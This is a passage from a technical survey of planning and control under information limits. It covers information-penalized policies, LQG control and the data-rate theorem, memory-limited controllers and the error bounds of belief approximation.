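When β is above 1, the coin toss still satisfies all the conditions and remains the best policy that ignores the clock, but it is unstable. Suppose the agent leans slightly towards right at even steps and left at odd steps. Each lean makes the opposite lean at the neighbouring steps more useful, so an update turns a lean of small strength m into one of roughly βm. At β = 1.5, a strength of 0.01 grows to 0.11 after six updates and 0.80 after thirteen. An algorithm that updates each phase of the clock this way will almost never settle on the coin toss. A method that searches only among policies that ignore the clock can find the coin toss,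 but misses the better solution.

This agent would do better with memory than with a clock. If it remembers its last action and is penalized only for how much the new action depends on it, then at β = 1.5 it switches 82% of the time and uses 0.31 bits, for a free energy of 0.328. To switch 87% of the time, as the agent with the clock does, it would need 0.44 bits instead of 0.63. The agent with the clock fails to switch whenever exactly one of two successive actions departs from the schedule, whereas the agent with memory responds to the action it actually took. The switching rate of the agent with memory also rises smoothly with β, without a threshold.

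### A robot on a schedule

In a second example from Fox and Tishby, a robot carries items from the left end of a corridor to the right. It can be at either end, loaded or empty, so there are four states. Its actions are to move left, move right, pick up and put down, and each fails with probability 0.2. The robot can pick up items only at the left end and earns a reward for putting one down at the right. Its location sensor is correct with probability 0.88 and its load sensor with probability 0.7.

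When β is low, information processing is heavily penalized, so the robot acts almost at random and the clock gives little information about where it is. As β rises, the robot follows its sensors more closely and behaves more regularly, which makes the clock more informative. Eventually the clock becomes a better guide to the load than the load sensor, and the best policy that the algorithm finds changes from steady to period 2. The robot then uses odd and even steps to decide when to move, and its location sensor to decide where to move and whether to load or unload. At a higher β, the clock also becomes a better guide to location than the location sensor, and the period doubles to 4. In the limit, the robot unloads on schedule even when its sensors indicate that it is empty or in the wrong place.

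Even a robot that ignored its sensors and repeated the cycle of picking up, moving right, putting down and moving left would be at the right end for 83% of its scheduled deliveries, despite the failed moves.

Fox and Tishby conjecture that larger systems could go through endless period doublings and become chaotic, so that an agent might be unable to predict its own future actions. Their only evidence is these two small examples. In the clock example, the alternating policy is provably better than the steady one. But the robot's periods come from an algorithm that may stop at a local optimum, so the best policy may not have period 4.

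### A cap on attention in the long run

*Rationally inattentive control of Markov processes* (Shafieepoorfard, Raginsky and Meyn, 2015) minimizes long-run average cost under a fixed limit R on information, instead of penalizing its use. The agent has no memory but can design its own sensor, which may send any signal whose mutual information with the current state is at most R nats.

If the set of possible signals is fixed, choosing the sensor and the policy together is a non-convex problem even for a single decision. The problem is simpler when the agent can also choose the signals. By the data-processing inequality, a signal consisting only of the recommended action contains no more information than the original signal, and it leads to the same behaviour. The sensor and the policy therefore merge into one rule, π(a | w).

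Shafieepoorfard and colleagues then treat the long-run frequencies of states and actions as the unknowns. The agent must enter each state as often as it leaves it, and the multiplier h(w) on this condition acts as a relative cost-to-go, like ν above. For a given state distribution, the remaining problem is a rate-distortion problem with distortion c(w, a) + Σ p(w′ | w, a) h(w′), and its solution has the Gibbs form.

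The solution may, however, produce a different state distribution from the one assumed. Shafieepoorfard and colleagues prove that a solution that reproduces the assumed distribution is optimal for that distribution. They call the resulting condition an information-constrained Bellman equation. Unlike the ordinary Bellman equation, it holds only on average over states, because the ceiling applies to average information. It reduces to the ordinary equation as R grows without limit.

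The designer must still compare all possible state distributions, and this outer problem is not convex, although the paper's abstract describes the whole problem as convex. Mixing two policies that respect the information ceiling can produce one that exceeds it. In the world of the clock example, always choosing left uses no information, and neither does always choosing right. But in an equal mixture of their long-run frequencies, the agent chooses left whenever the state is left and right whenever it is right, so the state and action share a full bit.

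### Information beyond past actions

Tanaka and colleagues charge for transfer entropy, the information that an action takes from the state beyond what the last n actions already provide:

Σ I(Wₜ; Aₜ | Aₜ₋ₙ, …, Aₜ₋₁), summed over time steps t

This suits a controller that receives sensor data over a limited link. The controller already knows its own past actions, so the link needs to carry only what can't be inferred from them.

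In ordinary planning with a visible state, some optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. With a penalty on transfer entropy, the optimal policy is generally random and also depends on past actions, because they help to predict the state without adding to the penalty. Tanaka and colleagues prove that the agent needs only the current state and its last n actions, and that for a given policy of this form, treating more past actions as known never raises the penalty. The lowest free energy for a small n is therefore an upper bound on the lowest free energy that an agent remembering all its actions could achieve.

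Their algorithm treats the defaults, one for each recent sequence of actions, as separate unknowns. A forward pass computes the state distribution and the defaults that the current policy implies. A backward pass then finds the exact best policy for those defaults, which is possible because the cost-to-go is linear in the state distribution when the defaults are fixed. Because there are only two blocks of unknowns and the algorithm optimises each exactly in turn, every limit point satisfies the necessary conditions for an optimum. Saddle points also satisfy these conditions, as the two-step example shows. The computation per round is proportional to the number of time steps and to the square of the number of states. With four actions, remembering one more action multiplies the computation by four.

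In the clock example, the amount of information an agent uses depends on how it is counted. Tanaka and colleagues let the default differ between time steps and don't count the agent's use of the clock as information. An agent can then alternate on schedule using no information, even with n = 0. By Fox and Tishby's measure, the same behaviour uses 1 bit per step.

### When the model may be wrong

All these planning methods assume the agent knows how the world responds to its actions. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues, 2016) drops that assumption. The agent has a belief μ(θ) over possible transition models θ for each state and action. As before, it incurs a penalty for departing from a fixed default policy. A second divergence term controls how far it departs from μ when it evaluates an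 action.

Let x(θ) be the expected cost of an action, including the discounted free energy that follows, if model θ is right. A cautious agent replaces the average of x with

κ ln Σ μ(θ) exp(x(θ)/κ)

where a smaller κ means less trust in μ. Suppose two models are equally likely, and the action costs 0 under one and 1 under the other. With κ = 0.5, the cautious agent evaluates the action at 0.717 instead of the average of 0.5, as if the worse model had a probability of 0.881. Reversing the sign of κ gives an optimistic agent, which evaluates the same action at 0.283. As κ grows, both return to the average, and as it shrinks towards zero, they consider only the worst or the best model.

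Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that if rewards are bounded and future rewards are discounted, the combined Bellman equation has a unique solution, and repeated backward updates converge to it from any starting point. This guarantee relies on a fixed default and is stronger than those for optimised defaults. Standard planning, planning that averages over models, and worst-case planning are limiting cases of the equation.

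The two divergence terms have the same mathematical form but different meanings. The penalty on the policy represents the agent's limited processing. For a cautious agent, the other term limits an imagined opponent that picks the model, and it would still make sense if the agent had unlimited capacity. The planner also evaluates every step as if a new model were drawn from the same belief. It therefore assigns no value to finding out which model is right, although an optimistic agent may still try uncertain actions because it overrates them.

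## Linear systems with Gaussian noise

The agents so far have had only a few states and actions. A drone or a thermostat deals with quantities that vary continuously, and engineers often model these with linear equations and Gaussian noise. Exact beliefs are easy to compute in such models, and some of the trade-offs between information and cost have explicit formulas. Engineers write x for the state, y for the observation and u for the action, which they call the control.

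### Estimation and control without limits

In linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, or LQG control, the state x is a list of n numbers that changes from step to step according to

x′ = Ax + Bu + noise

and the sensor reads y = Cx + noise. A, B and C are fixed matrices, and both noises are Gaussian and independent over time. The external cost is quadratic. If the state and the control are single numbers, this means a weighted sum of x² and u², so the controller tries to keep the state near zero without using large controls.

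If the belief about the state starts out Gaussian, it stays Gaussian, and a mean and a covariance matrix describe it fully. The Kalman filter computes both. At each step it predicts the next state from the old estimate, then corrects the prediction in proportion to how far the new reading differs from it. That proportion depends on the covariance, which doesn't depend on the readings, so the designer can compute the covariance in advance and the controller has to remember only the mean.

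A simple example is a single number x that doubles at every step unless the controller intervenes: x′ = 2x + u + v, where u is the control and v is noise with variance 1. The sensor noise also has variance 1. In the long run, the filter's prediction has an error variance of 4.236. Each new reading reduces this to 0.809, and the filter moves its prediction 80.9% of the way towards the reading. If the cost is x² + u², the best control is −1.618 times the estimate, as if the estimate were the true state.

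This split between estimation and control is the separation principle. The filter and the control gain of 1.618 both depend on the dynamics, but only the filter depends on the noise and only the gain depends on the costs. Kostina and Hassibi (2016), in *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control*, write the lowest achievable cost as the sum of a part due to noise in the state and a part due to estimation error. In this example, the two parts are 4.24 and 11.09.

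The filter's memory holds only one number here, but like the exact belief in the two-state example, it needs all of that number's digits.

### How many bits it takes to control a doubling state

Suppose that the sensor measures x exactly and control carries no penalty, so the external cost is J, the mean square of x. The only limit is on how much information reaches the controller at each step. The sensor's side and the controller's side both have unlimited memory.

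Let P be the error variance of the controller's estimate after it receives a message. The best control is −2 times the estimate, which cancels everything the controller knows about the next state. Twice the error remains, plus the new noise, so

J = 4P + 1

Before the next message arrives, the controller's uncertainty about the new state has variance J. The message has to reduce this to P, which takes ½ log₂(J/P) bits for Gaussian quantities. Substituting P = (J − 1)/4 gives

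bits per step = log₂ 2 + ½ log₂(J/(J − 1))

For a single Gaussian state, Kostina and Hassibi's general lower bound reduces to this formula and is exact. The last column of the table gives the weight γ per nat at which each value of J minimises the free energy, γ = 2J(J − 1).

| Mean square J | Error variance P | Bits per step | Price γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | very large | near 1 | very large |
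| 5 | 1 | 1.16 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 4 |
| 1.25 | 0.0625 | 2.16 | 0.625 |
| near 1 | near 0 | unlimited | near 0 |

J can't fall below 1, because each step's noise arrives after the controller has acted. Lowering the mean square from 5 to 2 takes a third of a bit, while lowering it from 2 to 1.25 takes two thirds.

### The data-rate theorem

The controller in this example needs at least 1 bit per step, however large a mean square the designer accepts. Any error in its estimate doubles at each step, so a message has to halve it again, which takes 1 bit. Below that rate, the mean square grows without limit.

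The data-rate theorem extends this to states with several components. An eigenvalue aᵢ of the matrix A is the factor by which a deviation in a particular direction grows or shrinks per step. The controller needs at least

Σ log₂|aᵢ| bits per step, summed over the eigenvalues with |aᵢ| ≥ 1

According to Kostina and Hassibi's history, Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter showed that a state with several components and bounded noise needs this rate. Girish Nair and Robin Evans showed that the same threshold applies when the noise is unbounded and the goal is to keep the mean square finite. Deviations that shrink by themselves don't appear in the sum, though a controller may still use information about them, but only to lower the cost.

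The theorem doesn't carry over directly to nonlinear systems. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) points out that driving a nonlinear system to a point, keeping it within a set and stabilising it from any initial state are fundamentally different problems, although similar methods handle all three in linear systems.

All these rates are lower bounds on the number of bits a digital link must carry. *Time-invariant Prefix Coding for LQG Control* (Cuvelier, Tanaka and Heath, 2022) presents a code that doesn't change over time and comes within a few bits of the corresponding bound.

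### Controllers without memory

The controller of the doubling state does not need its memory. The control cancels the part of the next state that the controller can predict, so earlier messages provide no information about that state. A controller that responds only to the current state achieves the same J at the same rate.

Memory becomes useful once the objective penalizes control, because the controller then leaves part of the deviation in place and can benefit from remembering how much. When the objective is to minimize the average of x² + u² with 1.5 bits of new information per step, the best controller with memory achieves 7.66 and the best linear controller without memory achieves 8.24. With unlimited information, both would reach 4.24.

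Fox and Tishby (2016), in *Minimum-Information LQG Control Part I*, work out the memoryless case for states with several components and noisy sensors. They put a price on I(y;u), the information that the control carries about the latest reading, and consider only controllers that are linear apart from added Gaussian noise. The best such controller works in three steps:

1. It estimates the state from the latest reading by least squares.
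2. It splits the estimate into independent modes, which are combinations of the state variables. It ignores some modes, and shrinks and adds noise to the others.
3. It multiplies the result by a fixed gain to get the control.

The noise in step 2 limits how much information gets through. Each mode has a value λ, which is how much the cost falls per nat when the controller starts to attend to that mode. λ is large if the sensor reveals a lot about the mode and controlling it lowers the cost a lot.

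Suppose the controller preserves a fraction d of the variance of its estimate of a mode. In Fox and Tishby's units, this lowers the cost by λd/2 and uses −½ ln(1 − d) nats. The marginal saving equals the marginal information charge when λ/2 = γ/(2(1 − d)), so the best fraction is

d = 1 − γ/λ if λ is greater than γ, and 0 otherwise

The controller therefore attends to a mode only if λ exceeds γ, or 1/β in the paper's notation. Each mode it attends to uses ½ ln(λ/γ) nats. (The paper's formula for the total rate loses the factor ½ partway through, and so ends with twice the correct rate.)

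For example, consider three independent numbers that are multiplied by 0.5, 0.9 and 2, respectively, at each step. Each has noise of variance 1, is fully observed, and has its own control, whose use is not penalized. The objective is to minimize the sum of their mean squares plus 4 per nat of information processed.

| Factor | Mean square without control | Value λ | Bits per step | Mean square with the best control |
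|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 6.48 | 0.35 | 2 |
| 2 | unbounded | 32 | 1.50 | 2 |

The controller ignores the number that shrinks fastest and holds the other two at a mean square of 2. For the number that doubles, it multiplies the state by 0.875, adds noise of variance 0.219, and applies −2 times the result. The rate of 1.5 bits matches the earlier calculation for J = 2, which confirms the factor ½.

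As the information penalty rises, the controller stops tracking one mode after another. Engineers often want a controller that tracks only part of the state, and here the penalty determines which quantities to leave out. In this example, the controller also stops tracking the middle number when the penalty exceeds 44.9. It tracks the doubling number at any finite penalty, because ignoring it would make the control cost unbounded.

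The values λ depend on the price. For the middle number, λ is 44.9 when the controller ignores it, but only 6.48 when the controller holds its mean square at 2, because less deviation is left to correct.

### How separation fails and when it returns

The classical controller with cost x² + u² multiplies its estimate by a gain of −1.618, however noisy the estimate is. For a controller with 1.5 bits per step and no memory, the best gain is −1.78. This controller corrects more strongly because it keeps no record of any deviation it leaves uncorrected.

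Its estimate also depends on its control, as it did for reactive agents, because the least-squares estimate depends on how much the state typically varies. Fox and Tishby find that separation generally fails in this way when the sensor is imperfect and the controller has no memory, even if information isn't penalized. Separation holds if the controller sees the whole state and information isn't penalized, or if the controller has unlimited memory.

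Fox and Tishby iterate the forward and backward equations until they converge. Each step requires only standard matrix operations, but the problem is highly non-convex and the equations can have several solutions. Restricting the search to linear controllers may also rule out the best one. Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1968 that a nonlinear controller can outperform every linear one when memory is limited, even if the dynamics are linear and the noise is Gaussian. Fox and Tishby conjecture that a linear controller is optimal for their problem under moderately strong conditions.

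They also describe a physical channel that would let their controller avoid coding readings in long blocks. The channel adds Gaussian noise to each mode, and limiting its signal power has the same effect as limiting information.

### When memory has a price too

In *Minimum-Information LQG Control Part II*, Fox and Tishby (2016) give the controller a memory and penalize all the information it uses at the same rate, whether it comes from memory or from the sensor. As in their work on reactive agents, they treat the memory as part of the world, so the solution for memoryless controllers also applies here.

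The controller can replace the contents of its memory with the least-squares estimate of the state given that memory. This leaves its controls unchanged and, by the data-processing inequality, can't increase the information used. The memory therefore never needs more than n numbers. With a memory of that size, the enlarged world has 2n numbers, but at most n modes are ever active, because the controller has no reason to control its memory except as a guide to the state.

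At each step, the controller combines its old estimate with the new reading using the same weights as a Kalman filter, then shrinks the result and adds noise. If the sensor measures the whole state exactly, the weight on the old estimate is zero, so a controller penalized equally for memory and sensing doesn't use memory. In the doubling example with cost x² + u², the controller with memory uses 1.5 bits of new information, or 1.61 bits counting what it carries over from its old estimate, and has a cost of 7.66. A memoryless controller that uses all 1.61 bits on the current state has a cost of 7.22.

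Memory is worth the resources it uses when the sensor doesn't measure the full state. Fox and Tishby's example has two masses, of 5 and about 3.9 kilograms, connected by springs and dampers. The controller can push each mass and gets a noisy reading of each position 20 times a second. The state consists of the two positions and two velocities, but a single set of readings doesn't show the velocities.

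As γ falls, the memoryless controller goes through two transitions, each adding a mode. It has two readings and two forces, so it can't go beyond two modes. The controller with memory goes through four transitions and ends up tracking and controlling the whole state. Its first and third transitions correspond to those of the memoryless controller. The second and fourth involve memory, and at each the external cost drops suddenly while the information rate jumps. The free energy doesn't jump, because the drop in cost equals γ times the increase in the information rate.

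Near such a jump, the equations have two stable solutions, one with the additional mode and one without it, and an iterative method can converge to either. Fox and Tishby started from the classical controller, which already uses memory, and gradually raised the penalty on information, the reverse of the order they recommended for passive problems. They suspect that the results are global optima.

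The jumps also weaken a result in Part I, where Fox and Tishby argue that the lowest information rate is a convex function of the cost. They derive this from how the solution changes with the weight that trades information rate against cost. Their argument covers only cost levels that are optimal at some weight, and a jump skips a range of cost levels.

### Why memory switches on suddenly

*Theory for Optimal Estimation and Control under Resource Limitations* (2024) reports similar jumps in simulations of a simpler problem, and *Theoretical Analysis of Resource-Induced Phase Transitions in Estimation Strategies* (Tottori and Kobayashi, 2025) explains them. In the 2025 paper's model, an organism estimates a single number that fluctuates around zero. It has a noisy reading of the number and a memory that holds one number and gradually picks up its own noise. The model imposes a penalty proportional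 to the squared speed at which the organism changes its memory, instead of limiting mutual information.

Only two ratios matter. One is r, the variance of the sensor noise divided by the intensity of the state's fluctuations. The other is s, which rises with the importance of accurate estimates and falls with the cost and noisiness of memory. Tottori and Kobayashi show that the organism leaves its memory unused unless

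2r²s ≥ (1 + 2r)²(1 + 4r)

This condition is necessary but not sufficient. It fails for every r if s is below about 22. At s = 1,000, it holds only for r between about 0.025 and 124. The organism doesn't need to remember anything if the sensor is very accurate, and if the sensor is very poor, the readings contain too little information to be worth storing.

The jump arises because the organism has to choose together how strongly to write readings into memory and how strongly to pull the memory back towards zero so that it doesn't drift. If Tottori and Kobayashi fix the pull and optimise only the writing, memory use rises smoothly from zero, but when they optimise both, it starts at a positive level. The fair-bit agent had a similar problem, since storing the bit didn't help unless the agent used it in the next step.

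Tottori and Kobayashi note that sudden transitions have appeared with both kinds of cost, mutual information and control effort, even though the equations are linear and the noise is Gaussian. They suggest that these transitions may be characteristic of limited resources in general. This is still a conjecture, because their analysis covers only one model with a single memory variable.

### Charging only for new information

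Free memory removes much of this difficulty, as it did for the economic agent of Steiner and colleagues. Tanaka, Mohajerin Esfahani and Mitter (2015), in *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information*, put a price on directed information:

Σ I(x₁, …, xₜ; uₜ | u₁, …, uₜ₋₁), summed over time steps t

This is the transfer entropy of the previous section with all past actions treated as known. Fox and Tishby's measure in Part II also includes the information that the new memory shares with the old one. This extra information can be infinite for a Kalman filter, because any part of the estimate that the new reading doesn't affect carries over to the next step as an exact real number.

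When memory is unrestricted, the best controller has three parts. A "virtual sensor" measures selected combinations of the state variables with added noise, a Kalman filter estimates the state from these measurements, and an ordinary control gain converts the estimate into a control input. Tanaka, Mohajerin Esfahani and Mitter prove that no other controller, linear or nonlinear, does better.

The design proceeds in the same order each time:

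1. Compute the control gain from the costs alone, as in classical LQG control. This also shows how much each kind of estimation error adds to the cost.
2. Find the error covariance that takes the least information to maintain while keeping the total cost below the target.
3. Choose a virtual sensor that produces this covariance, and build the Kalman filter for it.

Step 2 is a semidefinite program, a convex problem over matrices that standard software solves to global optimality. In the doubling example, it means choosing P. Estimation and control are separate again, although the costs now influence what the virtual sensor measures.

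| | Memory | Information that has a price | Estimation separate from control | Solution found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical LQG | free | none | yes | global optimum |
| Tanaka and colleagues (2015) | free | new information from the sensor | yes | global optimum |
| Fox and Tishby, Part I | none | everything used from the reading | no | possibly a local optimum |
| Fox and Tishby, Part II | shares a price with sensing | everything used from memory and the reading | no | possibly a local optimum |

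Tanaka and colleagues tested the method on a system with four state variables and randomly generated matrices. To reach a cost of 33, the controller needs 6.13 bits per step and a virtual sensor that measures three combinations of the variables. Allowing a cost of 40, about 20% higher, cuts the rate by almost half, to 3.27 bits, and the sensor then measures only two combinations. At a cost of 80, one combination and 1.60 bits are enough. As the permitted cost grows further, the rate approaches 1.17 bits, the minimum given by the data-rate theorem.

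Nobody has yet worked out the LQG case with separate penalties for memory and sensing, at least among the cases that Fox and Tishby list. Their two papers and the semidefinite program cover the cases where there is no memory, where memory is penalized at the same rate as sensing, and where memory is unpenalized. The passive problem with finitely many states also allowed any memory penalty in between.

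### Other kinds of noise, sensors and dynamics

Kostina and Hassibi derive a lower bound for other noise distributions by replacing the variance of the noise in part of their formula with its entropy power, which is the variance of a Gaussian with the same entropy. For a given variance, entropy power is highest for Gaussian noise, so Gaussian noise gives the highest bound. If the doubling state has Laplace noise, which is more sharply peaked and has heavier tails, a variance of 1 corresponds to an entropy power of 0.865. The bound at J = 2 is then 1.45 bits instead of 1.5. The minimum of 1 bit for stability stays the same.

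Kostina and Hassibi also show that a simple method comes close to the bound when the required cost is low. The sensor's side sends only a rounded version of the innovation, the difference between the true state and the controller's prediction. They note that for states with several components, applying reverse water-filling separately at each step is generally not optimal, because it treats the variances as given when they depend on how accurately the controller tracked the state earlier.

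In these studies the designer chooses what the controller measures. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?*, consider a fixed sensor instead. They prove that no controller can keep the state's mean square bounded unless the sensor's readings supply directed information about the unstable part of the state at least at the rate given by the data-rate theorem.

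A linear sensor with Gaussian noise always meets this condition in the doubling example, because uncertainty about the state grows until even poor readings are informative enough. The sensor supplies 1.19 bits per step when the noise has variance 1, and still supplies 1.002 when the variance is 100. A sensor that saturates can fail to meet the condition. If its output stays between −1 and 1 before noise of variance 1 is added, it supplies at most half a bit per step, so no controller can hold the doubling state with it.

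Supplying more than the minimum rate may not be enough either. Suppose a sensor reveals the size of x but not its sign. The belief can then have two narrow peaks far apart, so its entropy is low but its variance is large. Li and colleagues therefore add a term to the minimum rate that measures how much the beliefs differ from a Gaussian. For systems without noise in the dynamics, they prove that the estimation error goes to zero if the supplied rate exceeds this sum and the covariance of the beliefs behaves regularly. The extra term is zero for linear sensors with Gaussian noise, so the two thresholds coincide.

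Directed information remains relevant when the dynamics are nonlinear. Atay, Chandrasekaran and Kostina (2026) prove in *Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control* that for any such system the lowest achievable bit rate exceeds the minimum directed information by at most a logarithmic term and a small constant. Computing that minimum is much harder than in the linear case. The problem is convex for any fixed number of steps, but its size grows exponentially with that number, and the paper's numerical examples cover only four steps. In these examples, a system whose next state depends on the square of the current one needs more information than a comparable linear system at the same cost.

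Atay, Chandrasekaran and Kostina (2026), in *Single-Letterization of Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Static Time-Invariant Control (STIC) Systems*, study a class of nonlinear systems with finitely many states and actions, in which the next state depends only on the latest action. They prove that the minimum long-run rate is the lowest value of I(x; u | u′), where u′ is the previous action, over all steady behaviour that meets the cost target. Finding this minimum is a single convex problem of fixed size, which they believe is the first of its kind outside LQG control.

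The two-state world in the clock example belongs to this class. Its minimum rate is zero at every achievable cost because the previous action determines the current state.

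## Other approximations of the belief and the errors they cause

A Kalman filter can summarise its whole history in a few numbers because its beliefs are always Gaussian. Most exact beliefs have no such short form, and designers were approximating them decades before Fox and Tishby introduced a penalty on information. These earlier methods limit quantities other than information, such as the number of memory states or past observations.

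| Method | Limit on | Choice of summary | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price on information | information per step | lowest external cost plus the price | global minimum for one step, local minimum for many |
| Finite-state controller | number of memory states | lowest external cost | usually a local minimum |
| Point-based planning | number of beliefs in the plan | a sample of beliefs the agent can reach | smaller loss with a denser sample |
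| Belief compression | how many numbers describe a belief | closest reconstruction of the belief | small loss only if every reconstruction is very accurate |
| Factored belief | dependence between variables | closest belief with independent parts | limited average error if the state mixes |
| Finite window | number of recent observations | the latest ones | small loss if old evidence fades fast |

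### A fixed number of memory states

Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, found the lowest error that m memory states allow in a simple task. The world state has two possible values and never changes. The agent receives independent noisy readings, updates its memory by the same rule each time, and guesses the state from its memory alone. If both values are equally likely at the start, the lowest long-run error is

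1 / (1 + r^((m−1)/2))

where r is the largest likelihood ratio that any reading can give, divided by the smallest. With the sensor from the two-state example, which is right with probability 0.8, these ratios are 4 and ¼, so r = 16. The lowest error is 20% with two memory states, 5.9% with three and 1.5% with four. An exact reasoner's error would fall to zero.

To get this close, the agent has to update its memory at random. Suppose it has three memory states in a row, and each "left" reading moves it one place up and each "right" reading one place down. If the agent always moves, it spends much of its time in the middle, where it can only guess, and its error is 14.3%. If a contrary reading instead moves it away from either end with a probability of only 0.01, it spends almost all its time at the ends and is at the correct end 16 times as often as the wrong one. Its error is then 6.0%, and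 lowering the probability further brings the error arbitrarily close to 5.9%, though never exactly there. However, an agent at the wrong end takes 125 steps on average to leave it, which would be far too slow if the true state kept switching.

An agent can also save memory by using randomness instead of counting. Suppose it must decide whether a coin lands tails once in a hundred tosses or once in a million. An agent with two memory states, "often" and "rarely", can switch to "often" at every tail and back to "rarely" with probability 1/10,000 at every head. It is wrong about 1% of the time. A deterministic agent that counts the heads since the last tail needs nearly 400 memory states to do as well. *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) proves that this saving has no upper limit. For any m, there are problems in which every deterministic agent with m states does hardly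 better than guessing, while a randomized agent with two states is almost always right.

Randomization seems to save less memory when memory is measured in bits. Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, proves that for any given problem, a deterministic agent needs at most a fixed number of extra bits to match the best randomized agent, however large the memory. With the 0.8 sensor, a simple four-state counter has an error of 5.9%, which is the limit for three states with random updates. In the coin example, the deterministic agent needs 9 bits and the randomized agent needs 1. The two results are compatible because the number of extra bits depends on the problem and can be arbitrarily large.

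A clock can save memory here, as it did for reactive agents. Thomas Cover found a rule with only four memory states whose error goes to zero, but the rule changes over time, so the agent needs a clock that can count without limit.

In a general POMDP, an agent with a fixed number of memory states is called a finite-state controller. Each memory state determines an action, and each observation determines a move to another memory state, possibly at random. Solving a set of linear equations gives a controller's expected future cost from each pair of memory state and world state. The designer then changes the controller to lower that cost, as Pascal Poupart and Craig Boutilier (2003), among others, did for controllers of a chosen size. In a passive problem, a finite-state controller is Fox and Tishby's agent with no penalty on information.

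Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022) note in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* that searches for finite-memory policies give no guarantee of how close the result is to the best policy with full memory. According to Fox, the best agent without memory can be arbitrarily worse than the best agent with memory.

Even so, a few memory states can be useful, for example in searching for the source of an odour, where an agent moves over a grid and occasionally detects a whiff. *Deep reinforcement learning for the olfactory search POMDP* (2023) describes the standard approach, in which the agent keeps a full distribution over its position relative to the source and tries to minimise the expected search time. Verano, Panizon and Celani (2023) instead optimised finite-state controllers for this task and found that a small set of memory states can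 work as a rough clock and a coarse map.

### Fewer beliefs or shorter ones

Point-based planners keep the agent's belief exact and reduce the computation needed for planning. They work out the best plan only for a sample of beliefs that the agent is likely to reach, and use those plans at all other beliefs. This works because a plan's expected loss is linear in the belief. In the two-state task where wrongly naming left has a loss of 3 and wrongly naming right a loss of 1, the expected losses are 3(1 − b) and b, where b is the belief in left. These are equal at b = 0.75, so a planner that samples one belief on each side of 0.75 finds both lines and can choose the best answer at every belief.

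With longer plans, the sample may miss some lines. If a belief differs from the nearest sampled belief by a total of ε, summed over states, any plan's expected cost differs between the two by at most ε/2 times the range of that plan's costs. Using the sampled belief's plan therefore adds at most ε times the largest such range to the agent's expected cost. The worst-case error bound depends on the largest distance from any belief to its nearest sampled belief, and keeping that distance small takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of states.

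In *A Model Approximation Scheme for Planning in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, Zhang and Liu (1997) simplify the planning problem by supposing that an oracle always tells the agent which region the state is in. They solve this easier problem and use its solution to build a policy for the original one. Smaller regions make planning faster but the approximation worse.

Belief compression represents the belief itself with fewer numbers. Nicholas Roy and Geoffrey Gordon (2002) looked for the few directions in which beliefs vary most, as in principal component analysis, and described each belief by its position along those directions. The designer limits how many numbers describe each belief and chooses them to reconstruct the original as accurately as possible.

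An accurate reconstruction of a belief can still lose the part that matters for action. Suppose the probability a robot assigns to being in the east wing of a building is 0.1 or 0.9, equally often. Independently, the probability it assigns to the floor ahead being wet is 0.01 or 0.05, also equally often. Crossing a wet floor has a cost of 50 and a detour has a cost of 1, so the robot should take the detour when the probability of a wet floor exceeds 0.02. The cost does not depend on the wing.

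If the summary can hold only one of these two beliefs, keeping the one about the wing gives the closest reconstruction. Leaving it out would produce about 460 times as much squared error as leaving out the belief about the floor. KL divergence leads to the same choice, because the average error is 0.53 bits without the wing and 0.01 bits without the floor. The robot then always treats the chance of a wet floor as 0.03 and always takes the detour, at a cost of 1. If it had kept its belief about the floor instead, it would have taken the detour half the time, and its average cost would have been 0.75. With a low enough penalty on information, a robot would store something about the floor and nothing about the wing, because information about the wing never lowers its external cost.

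Poupart and Boutilier's value-directed compression avoids this mistake by keeping only the linear functions of the belief that predict expected costs, now and after any later actions and observations. The free-energy method also uses the costs to determine what to store, but it can store something partially, with noise, when storing it exactly would use too much information.

### How old errors fade

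An agent that approximates its belief at every step bases each update on a belief that is already wrong, so its errors could build up. Boyen and Koller (1998), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, prove that random changes in the state prevent this. Take the two starting states whose next-state distributions overlap least, and call the overlap the mixing rate η:

η = min over w₁, w₂ of Σ min(p(w′ | w₁), p(w′ | w₂)), summed over w′

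If b is the exact belief and b̂ the approximate one, then pushing both through the transition probabilities shrinks the divergence between them:

D(b′‖b̂′) ≤ (1 − η) D(b‖b̂)

This is because a fraction η of the probability ends up in the same place wherever it started. In the two-state example, η = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so each step removes at least 40% of the divergence, and often more. For example, if the exact belief in left is 0.895 and the approximate one is 0.8, the divergence falls by 76%, from 0.047 bits to 0.011.

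The next observation also reduces the divergence on average, but a surprising one can increase it. Here, a "left" reading lowers it to 0.004 bits, and a "right" reading raises it to 0.013 bits.

If each new approximation adds at most ε to the divergence from the exact belief, the expected total never exceeds

ε + (1 − η)ε + (1 − η)²ε + … = ε/η

which is 2.5ε in the example. The bound gives no information if η = 0, as when the state never changes. It is also very weak when the state has many parts. Boyen and Koller consider N independent yes-or-no variables that each flip with probability f. Each variable by itself has a mixing rate of 2f, but the rate for all of them together is at most (4f)^(N/2). With 20 variables and f = 0.05, each one mixes at a rate of 0.1 and the whole at a rate of no more than one in ten million. The bound on the total error is then at least ten million times ε.

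They recover a useful bound by using an approximate belief that treats the variables as independent. The combined rate is then the lowest of the separate rates, here 0.1, even if the exact belief contains correlations. If the parts of the world influence each other, the rate is at least (η/k)^q, where η is now the lowest rate of any part, and each part depends on at most k parts and influences at most q. With η = 0.4 and k = q = 2, this bound is 0.04.

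Boyen and Koller tested this kind of factored belief on models of a water purification plant and of freeway traffic. It made updating orders of magnitude faster with little loss of accuracy. However, their guarantee is about the distance between beliefs, so it would not have shown that the robot had dropped the wrong variable.

### Bounds on the loss itself

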